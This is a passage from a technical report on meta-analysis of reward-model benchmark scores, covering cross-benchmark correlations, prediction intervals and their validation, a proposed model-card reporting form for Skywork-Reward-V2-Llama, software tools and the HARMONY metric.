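| RM-Bench | 0.39 |
| RMB | 0.05 |
| PPE Preference | −0.03 |

With 24 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the last three rows are compatible with no relationship. One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, considerably lowers the correlations for RMB and PPE Preference, because it does very well on RewardBench and very badly on those two benchmarks. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.19 and 0.17.

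RMB and PPE Preference have a correlation of 0.80, or 0.71 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, but neither agrees much with RewardBench. This may be because both rely more on overall ratings or votes than on checked answers. For a user whose task resembles one of these two benchmarks, the other would be more informative than RewardBench.

Averaging over several benchmarks helps. RewardBench scores correlate more strongly with the mean of the other six benchmarks (0.68) than with five of those six individually. Among the 14 models that score above 90% on RewardBench, the correlation with the mean falls to 0.45, partly because their RewardBench scores differ so little. An average can therefore separate good reward models from poor ones more reliably than it can rank the best.

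Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less correlated for other groups' models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suggest that developers may have optimized for the first version. Other groups' models also vary in more ways, which could weaken the correlation too.

Correlations with social tests are equally mixed. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a rank correlation of 0.80 between RewardBench scores and accuracy on their labeled datasets. The correlation was 0.56 for avoiding racial stereotypes and −0.37 for avoiding gender stereotypes. With so few models, the negative correlation isn't clearly different from zero, but it gives no reason to expect less gender bias from a model with a better RewardBench score. The wide range of quality among the models, some of which score below chance, also raises the 0.80 correlation. Among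 the five strong models the researchers studied closely, the ranking on RewardBench didn't match the ranking on safety, moral norms or ethics.

### Testing the prediction intervals

The comparisons above use whichever tests happen to include the right models. A proper validation would make forecasts by a fixed rule and count how often their intervals contain the actual result.

Analysts can first test prediction intervals on the data they already have, by leaving out each of the seven benchmarks in turn, calculating the interval from the other six, and checking whether it contains the missing score. For Skywork-Llama, Skywork-Qwen and INF-ORM, 18 of the 21 intervals do. The three that don't are all for RewardBench.

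| Reward model | Interval from the other six benchmarks | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 61% to 95% | 96.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen | 62% to 87% | 93.7% |
| INF-ORM | 54% to 83% | 95.1% |

With so few forecasts, a success rate of 86% would seem reasonable for a 95% interval if the 21 forecasts were independent. But they cover only seven benchmarks, and the intervals miss the same one for every model. Leaving out a benchmark also can't show what happens when researchers invent a new kind of test.

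Forecasting results on benchmarks before their release would be a harder test. An analyst would publish the list of reward models, the scale, the formula and the intervals, along with a rule for which future benchmarks count. Someone would then run the models on each qualifying benchmark as it appeared and record every result. Without the rule, an analyst could easily exclude a benchmark that didn't fit the forecast by saying it measured something else.

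The interval score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalizes wide intervals as well as misses. Counting successes alone would give a perfect score to an interval from 0 to 100%, which always contains the result. For a 95% interval, the interval score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval, and lower is better. For Skywork-Llama on *RMGAP*, the prediction interval scores 47. The confidence interval for the mean is only 15 points wide but misses the result by 10 points, so as a forecast it would score 15 + 40 × 10 = 415.

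Checking whether 95% prediction intervals achieve their stated coverage would require many benchmarks. If true coverage were 80%, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 33 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall. Running 33 reward models on one new benchmark wouldn't provide these, because anything unexpected about that benchmark would affect all the models.

Economists have already tried this kind of validation. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, grouped studies that estimated similar effects, set aside one study in each group, and predicted its result from the others. Their three collections were psychology experiments repeated at many sites, microcredit trials, and trials of "nudges" meant to change people's behavior. When they assumed that all the studies in a group had the same true effect, so that only sampling error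 separated the results, the prediction intervals contained the held-out results less often than the nominal rate in all three collections. Coverage reached the nominal rate only when they allowed true effects to differ between studies. For many groups, the estimated differences were considerably larger than the published standard errors.

Margins of error on reward model benchmarks can also overstate robustness. If Skywork-Llama had the same true accuracy on every test, the estimate from the seven benchmarks would be about 83%, and sampling error would rarely move a new result more than 3 points from that. But it scored close to 68% on all three later tests.

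The method of Schorfheide and You would transfer well. Each reward model would form a group, with six benchmarks used to make the forecast and one to check it. Pooling the groups would give a steadier estimate of τ than a single model would. But Schorfheide and You assume that studies are independent, and results from reward models tested on the same benchmarks are not. An analyst would have to set aside the same benchmark for every model and treat all the results on it as one cluster.

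Testing forecasts on finished studies is faster than waiting for new benchmarks. Li and colleagues did this in psychology, making blinded forecasts of the infant replication projects described earlier. They also ran simulations covering 81 scenarios. Correcting for selective publication generally improved the intervals, but no model was both the most accurate and the best calibrated, meaning its intervals contained the actual result about as often as stated. Adding study features helped only when those features explained the differences between results and varied across the new sites.

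Someone could do the same for reward models now, using the scores available in July 2025 to forecast scores on every benchmark published since. The data would include *RMGAP*, the votes from Jia and colleagues, and *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a role-play benchmark that also tested both Skywork models. The forecasts would be blind only if whoever chose the formula and the benchmarks had not seen the later scores.

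## What a report should contain

A developer could publish the results of a meta-analysis as a short form on a model card, the documentation released with a model. The form below has eleven items, each meant to prevent a particular misreading of an average score.

| Item | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Population of datasets | The results apply to any prompt in any language |
| Rule for including benchmarks | The benchmarks are a neutral sample, even if someone chose them after seeing scores |
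| Outcome and scale | 75% means the same with two responses as with four, or predicts success in training |
| Forest plot | The model scores close to its average everywhere |
| Mean with confidence interval | Other benchmarks of the same kind would give the same average |
| τ with its interval | A handful of scores is enough to measure consistency precisely |
| Prediction interval | The confidence interval covers the next dataset |
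| Chance of passing a threshold | An average above the required accuracy guarantees that accuracy on new data |
| Results with each dataset left out | Every benchmark matters equally to the conclusion |
| Missing results | Unreported scores would look like the reported ones |
| Known overlap with training data | A high score always reflects good judgment rather than familiar test items |

The developer should write down the first three items before running any tests. But the threshold depends on the user, so a model card can give the chances for several common thresholds.

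A forest plot shows each dataset as a row, with a square at the estimate and a horizontal line for its confidence interval. Datasets with more weight in the mean have larger squares. The mean appears at the bottom as a diamond as wide as its confidence interval. Piccolo and colleagues also draw the prediction interval as a dashed line in the bottom row, which lets readers compare it with the scatter of results above. On large preference benchmarks the horizontal lines are very short, so readers mostly see the scatter of the squares.

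### The form for Skywork-Llama

The table below fills in the form for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, using the illustrative figures from earlier sections. The last column lists what public data can't supply.

| Item | Entry | Not publicly available |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Public benchmarks with a broad mix of prompts, as of July 2025 | |
| Inclusion rule | Seven benchmarks, chosen for harder tests or closer links to downstream performance | A list fixed before testing |
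| Outcome and scale | Published accuracy, analyzed in log-odds, with mixed formats | Exact standard errors |
| Forest plot | Seven scores from 77.3% to 96.4% (next table) | |
| Mean | 87% (78% to 93%) | |
| τ | 0.72 (0.46 to 1.61), or typically 77% to 93% accuracy | |
| Prediction interval | 51% to 98% | |
| Chance of exceeding 70%, 80%, 90% | 90%, 75%, 37% | |
| One dataset left out | 61% to 95% without RewardBench, little change otherwise | |
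| Missing results | None of the seven | Scores of abandoned versions on each benchmark |
| Training overlap | No known overlap in the preference data after filtering | Overlap in the base model's training data |

The entry for the inclusion rule is the weakest, because the list of benchmarks wasn't final when testing began. Liu and colleagues tracked an early version of the model on six of the seven benchmarks, for the good reason that RewardBench 2 didn't exist yet, and added it later.

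The next table has the numbers for the forest plot, along with the prediction interval after leaving out each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4% | 95.7% to 97.0% | 61% to 95% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 82.4% to 85.7% | 45% to 98% |
| PPE Preference | 77.3% | 76.6% to 77.9% | 52% to 98% |
| PPE Correctness | 83.4% | 81.9% to 84.8% | 46% to 98% |
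| RMB | 86.4% | 86.0% to 86.8% | 44% to 98% |
| RM-Bench | 92.8% | 91.3% to 94.1% | 45% to 98% |
| JudgeBench | 80.0% | 75.5% to 83.9% | 49% to 98% |

The confidence intervals use the approximate standard errors calculated earlier. The intervals in the last column are wider partly because they are based on six datasets instead of seven, which raises the multiplier from 2.45 to 2.57.

### Costs and software

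The form requires no test runs beyond those needed for an ordinary results table. The seven benchmarks contain roughly 190,000 responses, assuming PPE Correctness has 2,500 prompts. A scalar reward model scores each response once. A generative model needs far more compute. At 4,000 tokens per critique, one critique for each of RMB's 25,845 items would take about 100 million tokens. Fitting the meta-analysis takes at most a few seconds on a laptop.

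Item-level data is also easy to release. For a scalar model, a file with an identifier for each item and a score for each response would take up only a few megabytes. Analysts could use it to calculate the correct standard errors, the correlation between related comparisons, and the number of items that only one of two models gets wrong. Piccolo and colleagues released their systems' predictions for every text, along with their analysis scripts, so that readers can recalculate every number.

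Scores for each question are harder to publish when a benchmark is private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. Releasing question identifiers and scores without the text would preserve most of that protection.

Adding benchmarks is the expensive part, because someone has to write and label them. As calculated earlier, going from 7 to 20 benchmarks would raise the lower prediction limit only from 51% to 60% if the estimates stayed the same. A developer with a specific use in mind would do better to spend the money on labels for that use.

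The R package *metafor* covers nearly all of the calculations:

- `escalc` converts counts of right answers to log-odds and sampling variances.
- `rma` fits the random-effects model by REML, and the option `test="knha"` adds the Hartung-Knapp correction.
- `confint` gives the interval for τ, and `predict` gives the prediction interval.
- `forest` draws the plot, and `leave1out` refits the model without each dataset.
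- `rma.mv` fits three-level models, and `rma.glmm` fits the binomial-normal model.

The `knha` option also bases the prediction interval on a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Without it, the package uses the normal multiplier, which makes the interval too narrow for seven datasets. In Python, `combine_effects` in *statsmodels* offers the Paule-Mandel and DerSimonian-Laird methods, but the user has to calculate the prediction interval separately.

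### Reporting standards to build on

The closest standard in medicine is TRIPOD-SRMA, a 26-item checklist from 2023 for reviews and meta-analyses of clinical prediction models. Snell, Levis and colleagues explain that these reviews differ from reviews of treatments because they focus on a model's predictive performance rather than on effect sizes. Reward model reports have the same focus. The guideline also has a separate 12-item checklist for abstracts, which is a precedent for a short form alongside a full report.

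Standards for AI evaluation are newer and focus more on how researchers choose and run tests. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure, state what they leave out, and check whether a benchmark is saturated. Those steps would help with the first three items of the form, but the remaining items are mostly about interpreting results, which is outside the guidance's scope.

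*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 with a section on analyzing and reporting results. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistics. Its announcement, *New Report*, warns that common methods may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or misjudge uncertainty. In AI 800-3, NIST analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, the family that includes the binomial-normal model. Adding a random effect for each preference dataset would let the same approach estimate τ for a reward model.

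Three projects offer places to publish the form. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short evaluation summary that developers link from the model card. Its example for Qwen3-4B-Base lists results on 11 benchmarks and marks the metric as unavailable for six, so readers can see what is missing. The results table has columns for the metric and the prompting method but none for uncertainty. Adding the mean, τ and prediction interval would take only a few more rows.

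*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared file format and a public database for the underlying results. The format has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, and an optional file for item-level results. It also records how each test was run, which can greatly affect the score. LLaMA 65B, for example, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because two groups used different testing software. Anyone who mixed such scores in a meta-analysis would mistake differences in software for differences between datasets.

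*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines this database with information about benchmarks and models, and flags gaps in the reporting. Its audit covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, and none linked to a preregistered plan, where a rule for including benchmarks would go. Of the combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party.

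Their system would need some changes for reward models. It checks whether a report includes the temperature (a setting for randomness in generated text) and the maximum output length, but a scalar reward model has neither. It would be more useful to check for the number of items, the response format and how ties are treated. The system also flags scores from different sources that differ by more than 5%, whether the benchmark has 350 pairs or 16,000, which ignores sampling variance.

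### Domain tables, worst domains and HARMONY

Developers can also show uneven performance without a meta-analysis, most simply with a full table of results by domain. A table is the best option for readers whose use matches one of the domains. Someone who needs responses to follow strict formatting rules can look up Skywork-Llama's 66.2% on precise instruction following in RewardBench 2, and gains little from an interval covering all kinds of prompts. The table is less helpful for uses that no domain covers, and readers of a long table can easily mistake noise for a real weakness.

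Another option is to report only a model's score on its worst domain. This suits applications in which one serious weakness would rule a model out, or in which the developer can't control what users ask. On RewardBench 2, the worst-domain score separates the three reward models analyzed in this report more clearly than the average does. All three do worst on precise instruction following, where their scores range from 41.9% to 66.2%.

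The lowest domain score is biased downwards because it tends to come from a domain where sampling error reduced the score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten domains. Its lowest observed score would average about 74% with 100 pairs per domain, and about 78% with 1,000. Splitting the same data into more domains would lower it further. A worst-domain score therefore needs a confidence interval and a list of domains fixed in advance. Accuracy on new data could still fall below this score, since the new data may include harder domains.

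Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, HARMONY, for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. Let wᵢ be the share of items in domain i, aᵢ the model's accuracy there, and μ its overall accuracy. Each domain gets a mass

pᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²) / Σ wⱼ exp(−((aⱼ − μ)/b)²),

which is smaller for domains far from the average. For k domains,

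HARMONY = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k.

This is the entropy of the masses, scaled to equal 1 when the masses are all equal. The bandwidth b sets what distance from the average counts as far. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the domain accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02.

The researchers tested 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They found the domains automatically by grouping questions on which a model's predicted answers were similar. They then removed questions that were too similar. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on high-HARMONY benchmarks, such as BoolQ, but often shifted significantly on low-HARMONY ones, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. They removed a larger share of questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, which could explain part of the difference.

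HARMONY also works with ready-made domains. The values below were calculated for this report from the six domains of RewardBench 2, with the Ties score treated as an accuracy.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Worst domain | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 84.1% | 66.2% | 0.82 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 78.2% | 49.1% | 0.81 |
| INF-ORM | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.81 |

The three values are almost identical even though the models' accuracies in their worst domains differ by up to 24 points. This happens because b grows with the spread of a model's own scores. If Skywork-Llama's domain scores had the same pattern but ranged only from 83% to 91%, its HARMONY would still be 0.82. Domain sizes also affect HARMONY, and a model with the same accuracy in every domain would get 0.92 here.

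Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended HARMONY to describe the pattern of performance rather than the size of the differences, and they recommend using it alongside accuracy and domain results. It is most useful for comparing many benchmarks to see which averages one or two domains might dominate. τ is more informative for choosing a reward model because it keeps the size of the differences. HARMONY also covers only the domains inside a benchmark, so it can't replace a prediction interval for a new dataset.

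### When the interval is too wide to guide a choice

A developer who needs 80% accuracy can't conclude much from Skywork-Llama's interval of 51% to 98%. Piccolo and colleagues compared Jev with an encoder trained on the same dataset and found an equally inconclusive interval, so a developer might reasonably choose between those two on other grounds, such as speed or the cost of labels.

The interval still belongs in the report, because the average alone would suggest more certainty than the data support. The interval can also show that a model is good enough for a less demanding use. For example, Skywork-Llama has an estimated 95% chance of exceeding 60% on a new dataset of the same kind, which may be acceptable if the model is used only for a first pass through training data.

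For choosing between two reward models, the interval for their difference is often more useful than a separate interval for each. On broad benchmarks like the seven, it favors Skywork-Llama over Skywork-Qwen even though their separate intervals overlap. But the order reverses on *RMGAP*, so Skywork-Llama's advantage may not hold for other kinds of preference.

If the interval for the difference is also too wide, the developer can look for a tested domain that resembles the intended use. If there isn't one, the developer can label a few hundred pairs from the application and score them with both models.
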